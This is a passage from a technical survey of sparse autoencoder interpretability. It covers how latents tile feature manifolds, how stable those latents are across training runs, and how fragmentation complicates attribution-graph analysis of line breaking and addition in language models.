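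Michaud and colleagues suggest a second estimate of $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative. If features correspond to the skills that language models acquire as they grow, then the models' own scaling exponents might equal $\alpha$. Published exponents for the number of parameters are 0.07 and 0.34. Brill points out that the number of parameters may not be the right measure of capacity. If capacity instead grows with the width of the residual stream, Brill estimates that the observed exponent is about 0.39 times $\alpha$, so an exponent of 0.34 would imply an $\alpha$ of 0.88. The argument is also somewhat circular, because in Brill's model the exponent equals $\alpha$ only if the language model is in the harmless regime.

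The table shows how much depends on the choice. It assumes that $\beta$ is 0.05 for every feature, which is the pessimistic case.

| Basis for the estimate | α | Growth in features found with 10,000 times as many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent frequencies, by the model's definition | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10,000 times |
| Language-model scaling, lower exponent | 0.07 | 8,400 times |
| Language-model scaling, higher exponent | 0.34 | 1,400 times |
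| Latent frequencies, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 630 to 300 times |
| Higher exponent with Brill's conversion | 0.88 | 170 times |

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the troublesome regime. They are right to do so, because the estimates of $\alpha$ differ too much for frequencies alone to settle the question.

### Do latents have close neighbours?

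If latents tile a manifold densely, neighbouring latents should have similar decoder directions. With 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle, for example, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues therefore looked at how similar each latent's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbour's.

In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarities were much higher than for random directions, but few were extreme. Some dictionaries had a cluster of 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97. In a dictionary of 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of every live latent in this cluster was dead. It had never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so it can't be covering part of a manifold.

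Many of the live latents in the cluster respond to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation, but they wonder whether the autoencoder began to tile some manifold during training and the sparsity penalty then eliminated one latent of each pair.

The result was different in InceptionV1. A ReLU autoencoder with 7,680 latents was trained on layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, and a meaningful fraction of its latents had a very close neighbour. Tiling is a natural explanation, since orientation is continuous in that layer. The neighbours could also be duplicates. An L1 penalty is the same for one latent with an activation of 1 as for two identical latents with activations of 0.5, so nothing pushes training to merge them.

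Duplicates do occur in other vision models, and their number depends on the type of autoencoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports counts for DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In one set of dictionaries with about 32 active latents, the ReLU version averaged 26 duplicates, TopK 3 and BatchTopK none, while an autoencoder based on matching pursuit had 352. The low TopK counts make sense because a duplicate takes up one of only $k$ active latents. The ReLU count is also low, at about one per cent of the dictionary or less, so duplication may not account for everything in InceptionV1. Comparing what the neighbours fire on would show which are duplicates and which are tiles, since duplicates fire on the same images and tiles fire on adjacent orientations.

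The Gemma result does not rule out dense tiling on higher-dimensional manifolds. Latents that densely tile a curve have close neighbours because a curve has little room, but higher-dimensional manifolds have much more. If we scatter 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions, the typical nearest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.94, and spreading the directions evenly lowers it further. A dictionary could therefore use thousands of latents on such a manifold without any pair above 0.97, and the allocation model gives most reason to worry about these manifolds.

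### Does the geometry of a layer predict its scaling?

Zaher and colleagues linked the benefit of extra width to the geometry of each layer, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries (312 for the 2B model and 532 for the 9B model). Every layer has dictionaries of at least two widths, and three layers in each model have up to seven widths.

For each layer, they fitted the error as a power of width, with 50 active latents. They then compared the exponents with estimates of the activations' intrinsic dimension and curvature. To measure curvature, they fitted a flat subspace to the points around an activation and recorded how much more variance it left unexplained when they enlarged the neighbourhood from 30 points to 200.

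Widening the autoencoder helped less at layers with more curvature. Curvature alone accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the exponent across layers of the 2B model and 93 per cent in the 9B model. Curvature and the exponent both change smoothly with depth, so they could match by coincidence. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of adjacent layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83 and 96 per cent of the variation in the two models. The best curve based on depth alone explained 18 per cent in the 9B model and predicted worse than a constant in the 2B model.

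In Gemma, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together, so the researchers separated them with synthetic data. They generated 150 manifolds in 128 dimensions, varying curvature independently of intrinsic dimension, which ranged from 4 to 16. Thirteen of the manifolds were exactly flat. They trained TopK autoencoders on each manifold, with $k = 32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents. The table shows how much of the variation each property explained by itself among the 113 curved manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of at least seven.

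| Measured quantity | Intrinsic dimension | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 82% | 9% |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% |

Manifolds with six or fewer dimensions were left out because 32 active latents can capture their curvature directly. Following a curved $m$-dimensional surface near a point takes up to $m$ directions along the surface and $m(m+1)/2$ for the ways it can bend. That is at most 27 directions for $m = 6$, which is within the limit of 32, but up to 35 for $m = 7$. The flat manifolds left almost no error.

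The effect of intrinsic dimension on the rate agrees with the idea that $\beta$ falls as $m$ rises. The effect of curvature helps explain the Gemma results. At three layers of the 2B model with enough widths to estimate an error floor, the exponent of the removable error was nearly the same, between 0.38 and 0.40. A fit without a floor made the exponent seem to fall from 0.23 to 0.12 across these layers, so much of the apparent difference in scaling rate was a difference in the floor.

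An ideal coder could eliminate this leftover error. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary has a latent aimed at every point, so even $k = 1$ leaves no error. Zaher and colleagues' conference abstract was therefore too strong in describing the error as irreducible for any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold. The fuller version of the work makes the more defensible claim that added width reduces the error only slowly over the widths people can train.

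None of this shows how many latents each manifold has, because an activation is a sum of several manifolds and Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of the sum. Twenty independent circles, all present at once, form a surface with twenty intrinsic dimensions, and so does a single sphere in 21 dimensions. For the circles, 80 latents are enough to reproduce every point. Halving the excess L1 penalty takes about 1.4 times as many latents for the circles and about a thousand times as many for the sphere. The layers that have SAEs of several widths have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26, which could come from many simple features or a few complicated ones. The allocation model makes opposite predictions for these two cases.

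The synthetic experiment doesn't fill this gap, because each autoencoder had only one manifold to represent and no rarer features that also needed latents. A direct test would train autoencoders of increasing size on data containing several known manifolds, some rarer than others, and count the latents used for each manifold.

### The error that remains

Wide dictionaries still fail to reconstruct a substantial part of the activation. The allocation model suggests that rare features displaced by tiling account for little of this error, because they occur so seldom. In the simulation with 100 million latents, tiling leaves 97 million latents unavailable for the missing features, yet these features make up less than 0.1 per cent of all feature occurrences. The error from missing features would be about six times as large as without tiling, but still negligible.

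An error of 20 or 30 per cent must therefore have another source, unless $\alpha$ is much smaller than 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.07$, a dictionary of 131,000 latents with no tiling would miss about 40 per cent of feature occurrences. Rare features would then be an important part of the error, but any manifold with $\beta$ above 0.07 would be in the harmless regime.

Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise. When they trained autoencoders on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. With a mixture of structure and noise, the error would fall and then level off. Zaher and colleagues treat noise as an extreme case of high intrinsic dimension and add curvature as a second source of error, which would remain even if the activations contained no noise.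 Both explanations predict a similar bend, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Insufficient training can produce the same bend. Google trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about a million latents on 16 billion tokens, but Zaher and colleagues estimate that convergence would take about 60 billion. Their results therefore describe the dictionaries as released, which may not be close to the best possible at each width.

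Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, show how large this effect can be. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents, varying the dictionary width and the number of training tokens.

| Training tokens | Variance explained, 16,000 latents | Variance explained, 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 63.9% | 67.3% |
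| 640 million | 65.2% | 71.1% |
| 1.28 billion | 65.3% | 72.0% |

The narrow dictionary had almost stopped improving by 640 million tokens, while the wide one was still improving. The fitted curve levels off at 76 per cent with unlimited width and data, but that limit applies only to this layer and sparsity. A JumpReLU dictionary of 32,000 latents on the same layer, with about 100 active at a time, already explained 76.3 per cent.

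From these figures, unexplained variance falls with width at an exponent of about 0.05 after 128 million training tokens and 0.10 after 1.28 billion. The first exponent happens to match the one for the toy spheres, where tiling caused the shallow slope. Here, training on ten times as many tokens doubled the exponent, so a shallow scaling curve is weak evidence of tiling unless every width has been trained to convergence.

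## Do the same fragments appear again in another dictionary?

Some fragments appear again in other dictionaries. Haiku's character-count latents cover much the same ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, but more than half of a dictionary's latents can disappear when training starts from another random seed. Manifolds probably don't explain most of these disappearances. A smooth curve can often be divided in many equally good ways, but the usual measures of overlap would not detect most of that variation.

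### How freely can a circle be divided?

Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle and eight evenly spaced latents cover it. Rotating all eight by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so the random starting weights determine where each latent's range begins and ends.

The latents in two such solutions span the same plane. Neighbouring latents within each solution are 45 degrees apart, so a latent in one is never more than 22.5 degrees from its closest counterpart in the other. The best matches all have a cosine similarity of 0.92 at the worst rotation, and the average over all rotations is 0.97.

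Most comparisons treat two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If two dictionaries each have eight evenly spaced latents on a circle, every latent has a match that passes this test, however the two sets are rotated. The same is true with four latents each, where the worst match is 0.707. On the rippling five-dimensional curve that illustrated ringing, ten evenly spaced latents shifted by half a step still match at 0.90. Two dictionaries could therefore divide such curves in different places and still appear to agree completely.

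Latents from two dictionaries can match poorly when the shape has more dimensions. In eight dimensions, a plus-and-minus basis can be rotated so that every new direction is equally far from all the old axes. The best match for each of the 16 latents is a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. The two bases still span the same space and have the same average L1 penalty for points distributed uniformly on a sphere.

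### What fixes the cuts?

A curve with ends has no rotational symmetry, so sliding the latents along it changes the error. If only the nearest latent fires, the best arrangement on an evenly populated arc divides it into $n$ equal pieces with a latent in the middle of each. Shifting every latent by half a step leaves one end poorly covered and raises the squared error by a fraction of about $3/n$, which is 30 per cent for ten latents and 3 per cent for a hundred. The ends therefore constrain the latents' positions much more strongly when there are few latents.

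Uneven data also break the symmetry. With one active latent per point, the error at any place on the curve grows with the square of the gap between latents. For a fixed number of latents, the total error is lowest when their density is proportional to the cube root of the density of the data, so latents lie twice as close together where the data are eight times as dense.

Uneven spacing of values along the curve has the same effect. If all values are equally common, the data are densest where the network places values close together. The days of the week in Llama are an extreme case, since their activations form seven separate clusters and the natural places to divide the curve are the gaps between them.

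### Different seeds

The standard experiment changes only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder directions and by decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

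Two dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents. When nine seeds were used, about 35 per cent of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Overlap fell as the dictionary or $k$ (the number of latents active per input) grew, and rose with longer training.

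Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used an average instead of a threshold. For two dictionaries with $N$ directions of length one, their stability score is

$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ pairs each direction in one dictionary with a different one in the other, allowing sign flips. Over four runs on the image model DINOv2, the score was 0.54 for TopK and JumpReLU and 0.71 for ReLU with an L1 penalty. They read a score near 0.5 as roughly half the concepts surviving and half being replaced by unrelated ones. The same average could also come from every latent having a mediocre match. Rotated tilings of circles can't explain it, since eight latents on a circle would score at least 0.92.

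Their own design keeps each decoder direction close to weighted averages of data points, and it scored 0.93 with almost the same reconstruction quality as TopK. Part of that agreement may come from a shared starting point. The published pseudocode starts each direction at the centre of a cluster of data, so runs that use the same clusters would begin with the same dictionary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at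 most 5 per cent. The table compares types of autoencoder on the same layer.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, but this is weak evidence for manifolds. Manifolds could produce the difference, because TopK allows redundant latents on a circle while the L1 penalty favours latents close to the data. But a larger $k$ also gives more ways to reconstruct any activation, whether or not it lies on a curved manifold.

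### Different widths

The best evidence that a tiling can recur comes from character count. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that the similarities between decoder directions were fairly consistent too, including the ringing. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the latents.

The anchor can explain only part of the result. An end point determines where the ranges fall for a given number of latents, but not how many latents there are. If a larger dictionary used twenty latents for the count instead of ten, the ranges would still begin at the start of the line but would be about half as wide. Something else must keep the number of latents roughly constant, plausibly the diminishing returns from adding more latents to the curve.

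Latents in general often have matches in dictionaries of other widths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares dictionaries for two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. The paper's explanation is that the models have a fixed list of features and that larger dictionaries recover more of it, starting with the most common.

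As with stitching, however, matching directions can't rule out a finer tiling. Activations are more informative because the latents in a finer tiling would fire on narrower ranges. If a latent's range shrank to a sixteenth of its width, the correlation between the old and new activations would be about 0.37 at best. In the embedding models, 60 to 66 per cent of the latents had a counterpart in every larger dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7, so most of them can't be tiles that keep getting much narrower as the dictionary grows.

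Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Researchers who compare these dictionaries should allow for this, because agreement between them may be higher than independent training would produce.

### Different architectures

Latents for a year's decade and last digit appeared in most of the dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama. The architectures they compared all tended to use different latents for different days of the week, but the boundaries between days depended on the encoder. Two architectures can therefore both have a latent for Tuesday but differ in which latents are active at points between Tuesday and Wednesday.

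Years and days are poor tests of whether the cuts are arbitrary. Years are split into tokens and days form separate clusters, so any dictionary has an obvious place to divide them. A closed loop without such breaks would be a better test, and the orientation of curved lines in InceptionV1 is a good candidate. Researchers could train several dictionaries and check whether the tuning curves peak at different orientations in each.

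### Do manifolds explain the instability?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that dictionaries can differ between runs because one manifold has several equally valid bases or tilings. If so, groups of latents should span matching subspaces even where the individual latents don't match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly predicts that the starting weights and the regularisation will affect agreement on single directions more than on the subspaces around them.

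Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this prediction by pooling all the unstable latents in each run. The main directions of one run's pool accounted for the pools in other runs almost as well as for that pool itself. But this test is much coarser than one on individual manifolds, because the pool had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions the directions use) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, whereas the character-count curve needs about six dimensions. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions contains about 59 per cent of an average vector's squared length, so substantial overlap is expected by chance.

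The unstable latents also don't look much like pieces of manifolds. Their labels often described spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor". Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Latents that tile a strong, common manifold should carry much more of the activation. But by the circle calculation, shifted tiles on a curve could easily pass the 0.7 threshold and be counted as stable.

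Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example with 80 features in general directions and 20 more confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. This shows that crowding many features into a few dimensions can make latents unstable. Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the low rate, because four evenly spaced latents there would match any direction in the plane with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The learned latents must have been unevenly spread or pointed partly out of the plane.

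Bhalla and colleagues came closer to examining individual manifolds by comparing different autoencoders trained on Llama. Decoder directions aligned weakly across the autoencoders, and activations on random text aligned only slightly better. When they used only inputs from one manifold, such as sentences about the days of the week, the activations aligned strongly. This fits the prediction but is a weak test, because any autoencoder that reconstructs those inputs well must preserve the differences between them, regardless of why its latents differ from another autoencoder's. The autoencoders also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

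The same instability could have other causes, such as rare features. A dictionary with too few latents for all of them may learn different ones in each run. In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. But a latent that covers a narrow part of a common manifold also fires rarely, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by frequency alone.

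Absorption might contribute to the differences between runs if they absorb different parent features. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause, because absorption tends to get worse with fewer active latents and longer training, while runs with different seeds share more latents under both conditions. They attribute the differences to local minima, which are solutions that small training steps can't improve, even though better ones may exist.

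A theorem by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, helps to separate these causes. They prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if four conditions hold:

1. The runs use the same objective.
2. Both samples represent the same underlying data.
3. Training gets close to the best solution.
4. The best solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents.

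Local minima violate the third condition. A uniform circle violates the fourth, and no amount of data can repair that.

Some instability comes from too little training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, compared with 29 per cent after 50 million. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens. The remaining instability could come from symmetry or from local minima that longer training doesn't escape.

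Comparing the losses of different solutions would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders with several seeds on data with known manifolds, then replace the latents for a manifold in one run's dictionary with those from another run, including their encoder and decoder weights. If the two sets of latents differ but span the same subspace and give equal losses, that would support the manifold explanation. A consistently lower loss for one set would suggest that the other run had settled in a poorer local minimum.

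## What does fragmentation do to circuit and attribution-graph analysis?

Fragmentation makes a circuit harder to read. When several latents cover one quantity, it appears as several nodes in a diagram of the computation, and a single operation on it appears as many connections. Gurnee and colleagues described how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines both in terms of these fragmented latents and geometrically, and the geometric description was much simpler. But they needed the latents to find the mechanism.

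### From latents to a graph

An attribution graph shows how latents affect one another and the model's output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the feedforward blocks in that layer and every later one. For the prompt under study, they replace the feedforward blocks with these latents and add back whatever the latents fail to predict. They also freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and its latents affect one another linearly, apart from their firing thresholds.

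The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens and the errors that were added back. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from the decoder of $s$ to the encoder of $t$. The sum of all the edges into a latent is its value before the threshold applies.

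Around a hundred latents are active on each token, so the attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes, and the graph then accounts for about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Tiling adds to these numbers. When two of Haiku's count latents fire on the word "called", the graph has two nodes for one count, each with its own edges to whatever uses the count. On a prompt where the count is 100, the same variable appears as different nodes from these two.

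### A hundred links or one rotation

An attention head can compare the character count with the line width by scoring how well the current token matches the previous line break, where Haiku stores the width. Suppose ten latents cover the width, just as ten cover the count. Let $z_i$ and $d_i$ be the activations and decoder directions of the count latents, and $y_j$ and $e_j$ those of the width latents. With the head's weights in a matrix $W$, their contribution to the score is

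$$\Big(\sum_i z_i d_i\Big)^{\!\top} W \Big(\sum_j y_j e_j\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} z_i\, y_j\, \big(d_i^\top W e_j\big)$$

The right-hand side has 100 terms, one for each pair of latents. If two latents of each kind are active at a time, one prompt shows only four of these terms. Only about half of the pairs matter in practice, because a count can't exceed the width of its line, but seeing all of those would still take more than a dozen prompts.

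In the geometric description, the head performs one rotation. As a simplified case, place both quantities on a circle, with the count $c$ at angle $\omega c$ and the width $w$ at angle $\omega w$, and choose $\omega$ so that the whole range fits within one turn. If the head rotates the count forward by a fixed offset $\varepsilon$ before comparing the two, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(w - c - \varepsilon)\big)$$

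The score peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, for any line width. A straight-line representation can't produce this peak, because comparing two positions on it multiplies them, which gives a score that keeps rising with both.

Haiku's count curve lies in about six dimensions. A linear map can slide a curve along itself if the curve is made of sine and cosine waves, but not every rippling curve has such a map. Gurnee and colleagues found that these waves explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best set of the same number of directions, so Haiku's curve is close to that form.

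### How Haiku decides to break the line

The prompt describes the element with atomic number 13 and ends in "called", with too little room left on the line for "aluminum". Changing the atomic number to 50 makes the next word "tin", which fits.

In the graph, latents for the width of the previous line and for the current character count feed into latents for the distance to the limit. Those combine with latents for the planned word to activate a latent that predicts a line break. An ordinary graph holds attention fixed, so it would show that width information reached the current token but not why an attention head moved it there. The researchers therefore also attributed the attention scores to pairs of latents. The strongest pair was a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and one for a current count of 35 to 50.

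This pair led them to the boundary heads, the attention heads that make the comparison. They trained probes for each count and each line width, then passed both sets through one head's weights. The weights rotated the count curve so that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

These heads together separate all the distances from the end of the line. They usually come in sets of about three with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values.

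About a third of the way through the model, the latents that detect the approaching boundary don't respond to the next word. Later latents also respond to that word's length. One of these, the most influential in the graph, fires when the next word would cross the limit. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a latent that promotes "aluminum" and a boundary detector. Other latents suppress the break when the word just fits.

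Geometrically, this last step is a flat boundary. About 90 per cent of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining, $i$, and the length of the next token, $j$, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Haiku should break the line when $j$ is greater than $i$, and because the two vary independently, a single plane separates these cases from the rest. On real text, this plane achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning a token before a true line break scored higher than a token not before one 91 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining error occurs because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

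Latents can express the same boundary only if the weights on the edges from the latents for characters remaining change steadily from one range to the next, so that together they approximate a straight line. Each edge alone looks like a separate rule, such as "about ten characters remaining makes a break less likely".

A further experiment supports the account of the heads. Some heads that count characters attend to the string "@@" in lists of code changes, where it marks positions. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones were mostly related to code or delimiters.

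### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of reading a fragmented circuit a "complexity tax". A description in terms of latents can be true but needlessly complicated, because it misses structure that would shorten it. Once they had found the curves, they could describe most of the counting mechanism as a few rotations and sums.

They insist just as strongly that the latents made the discovery possible. They first tried to work without latents, partly to test whether latents were useful, but using probes and copying activations between prompts went badly. They trained probes for a mixture of token position and line width, which Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. They also looked for quantities along straight lines and didn't expect the line width to appear only on line-break tokens. From the latents, they learned which variables to look for and where.

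The geometric description also covers less of the circuit. It needs a variable whose value researchers can calculate at every token, which is easy for a character count and hard for most concepts. The researchers relied entirely on latents for the part of the circuit that chooses the word "aluminum". But geometry did help them find more boundary heads. After discovering one, they correctly predicted that others must exist, because a single head couldn't produce enough curvature.

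### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes to the answer. On one, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a latent for sums of about 92. On the other, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair of final digits, which activates a latent for sums ending in 5. The approximate sum and the last digit together give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the sign of chosen activations. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would make it 92. The routes are therefore largely separate, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answer.

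The latents for pairs of digits, which they call lookup-table latents, show that a curved representation isn't the only cause of fragmentation. Before its threshold, a latent's value is a sum of contributions from its inputs. If $f(a,b)$ is that value for the sum $a + b$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A latent that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. This means no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the graph needs an intermediate step. A full addition table for last digits has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. In a smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 latents were prominent on two-digit addition problems.

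### Arithmetic on circles

A neuron that multiplies two inputs doesn't have this limitation. If two numbers are angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a circle, then

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

so a few products are enough to add them. The feedforward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B do multiply two readings of the residual stream. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how this model adds, and found that it represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the period-2 circle gives an even number and the period-10 circle a last digit of 2, and the larger circles narrow down the size.

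Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's feedforward block, write to these circles. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Keeping them and removing all the other feedforward neurons in that layer left accuracy at 86 per cent. The neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs within a group add up to a vector pointing at the right place on the group's circle. The geometric account therefore still divides the computation into parts, but into far fewer than a table of digit pairs does.

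Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?". It adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model never answered with a month. It gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high.

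Finding a manifold doesn't show that the model computes with it. Llama represents the months on a circle, and rotating it by six months would be an obvious way to answer. But at the final token, where the model does the calculation, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18.

The Llama result doesn't show that Haiku's addition latents are fragments of similar circles, because the models differ and nobody has compared the circle and latent descriptions in either model. Ameisen and colleagues note that many of their latents resemble approximate and precise versions of circular addition. Others, such as a latent that promotes numbers starting with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

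### Grouping nodes by hand

When related latents aren't grouped, an attribution graph can make a general computation look like a set of special cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a graph for GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced this ability to neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Some of the transcoder's latents were much narrower. One affected the prediction only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many similar latents for other years.

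Ameisen and colleagues combine related nodes into "supernodes" to make graphs readable. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so treating them as one loses little. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder directions or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Later work has tried other ways of grouping latents automatically.

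Grouping latents by hand assumes that the members of a group play the same role on the prompt and push later nodes in the same direction. Latents that tile a curve can violate this assumption, because a low count and a high count should have opposite effects on predicting a line break. If one edge combines both effects, they partly cancel.

Adding up the activations of latents loses information, even when the latents are neighbours. In the idealised code with peaks at 45 and 55 characters, a count of 49 gives activations of 0.81 and 0.59, and a count of 51 gives the same values swapped, so the total is 1.40 in both cases. A supernode labelled "character count" would therefore show that Haiku is tracking the count, but readers couldn't determine the count from its total activation.

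Groups also don't carry over easily from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. A group made for one prompt may therefore share few latents with the group made for the next, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

### Why changing one latent can fail

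Researchers often test a latent's role by turning it up or down. This works best when the latent alone represents a feature. If several latents share a curve, changing one can move the activation off the curve. The table shows this for the idealised count code when the two latents' decoder directions are perpendicular.

| Change | Activations | Count given by the ratio | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
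| None | 0.81, 0.59 | 49 | 1.00 |
| First latent set to zero | 0, 0.59 | 55 | 0.59 |
| First latent doubled | 1.62, 0.59 | 47 | 1.72 |
| Both moved along the curve | 0.45, 0.89 | 52 | 1.00 |

Doubling the first latent changes the count by only two characters but makes the vector 72 per cent longer. Setting it to zero changes both the count and the strength. Changing the count without changing the strength requires a coordinated change to both latents. Real neighbouring latents have similar directions, so the exact numbers would differ.

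Larger moves have a similar problem. Adding the unit vector for the opposite side of a unit circle cancels the original point. If the target is a quarter of the way round, adding its vector at ten times the normal strength brings the angle within 6 degrees of the target, but makes the resulting vector ten times too long. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this when they changed Haiku's count because they first subtracted the old count's average.

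In experiments with attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues report that setting latents to zero is often not enough to change the output, so they use negative multiples of the original activations. To activate an inactive latent, they often set it well above its normal range. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Tiling could be one reason, since neighbouring latents still carry much of the same information, but missing latents and parallel routes would have the same effect.

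Staying close to the right geometry doesn't always solve the problem either. Feucht and colleagues removed the old position on each circle before adding the new one, but they still had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer Llama's answers. They think the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete.

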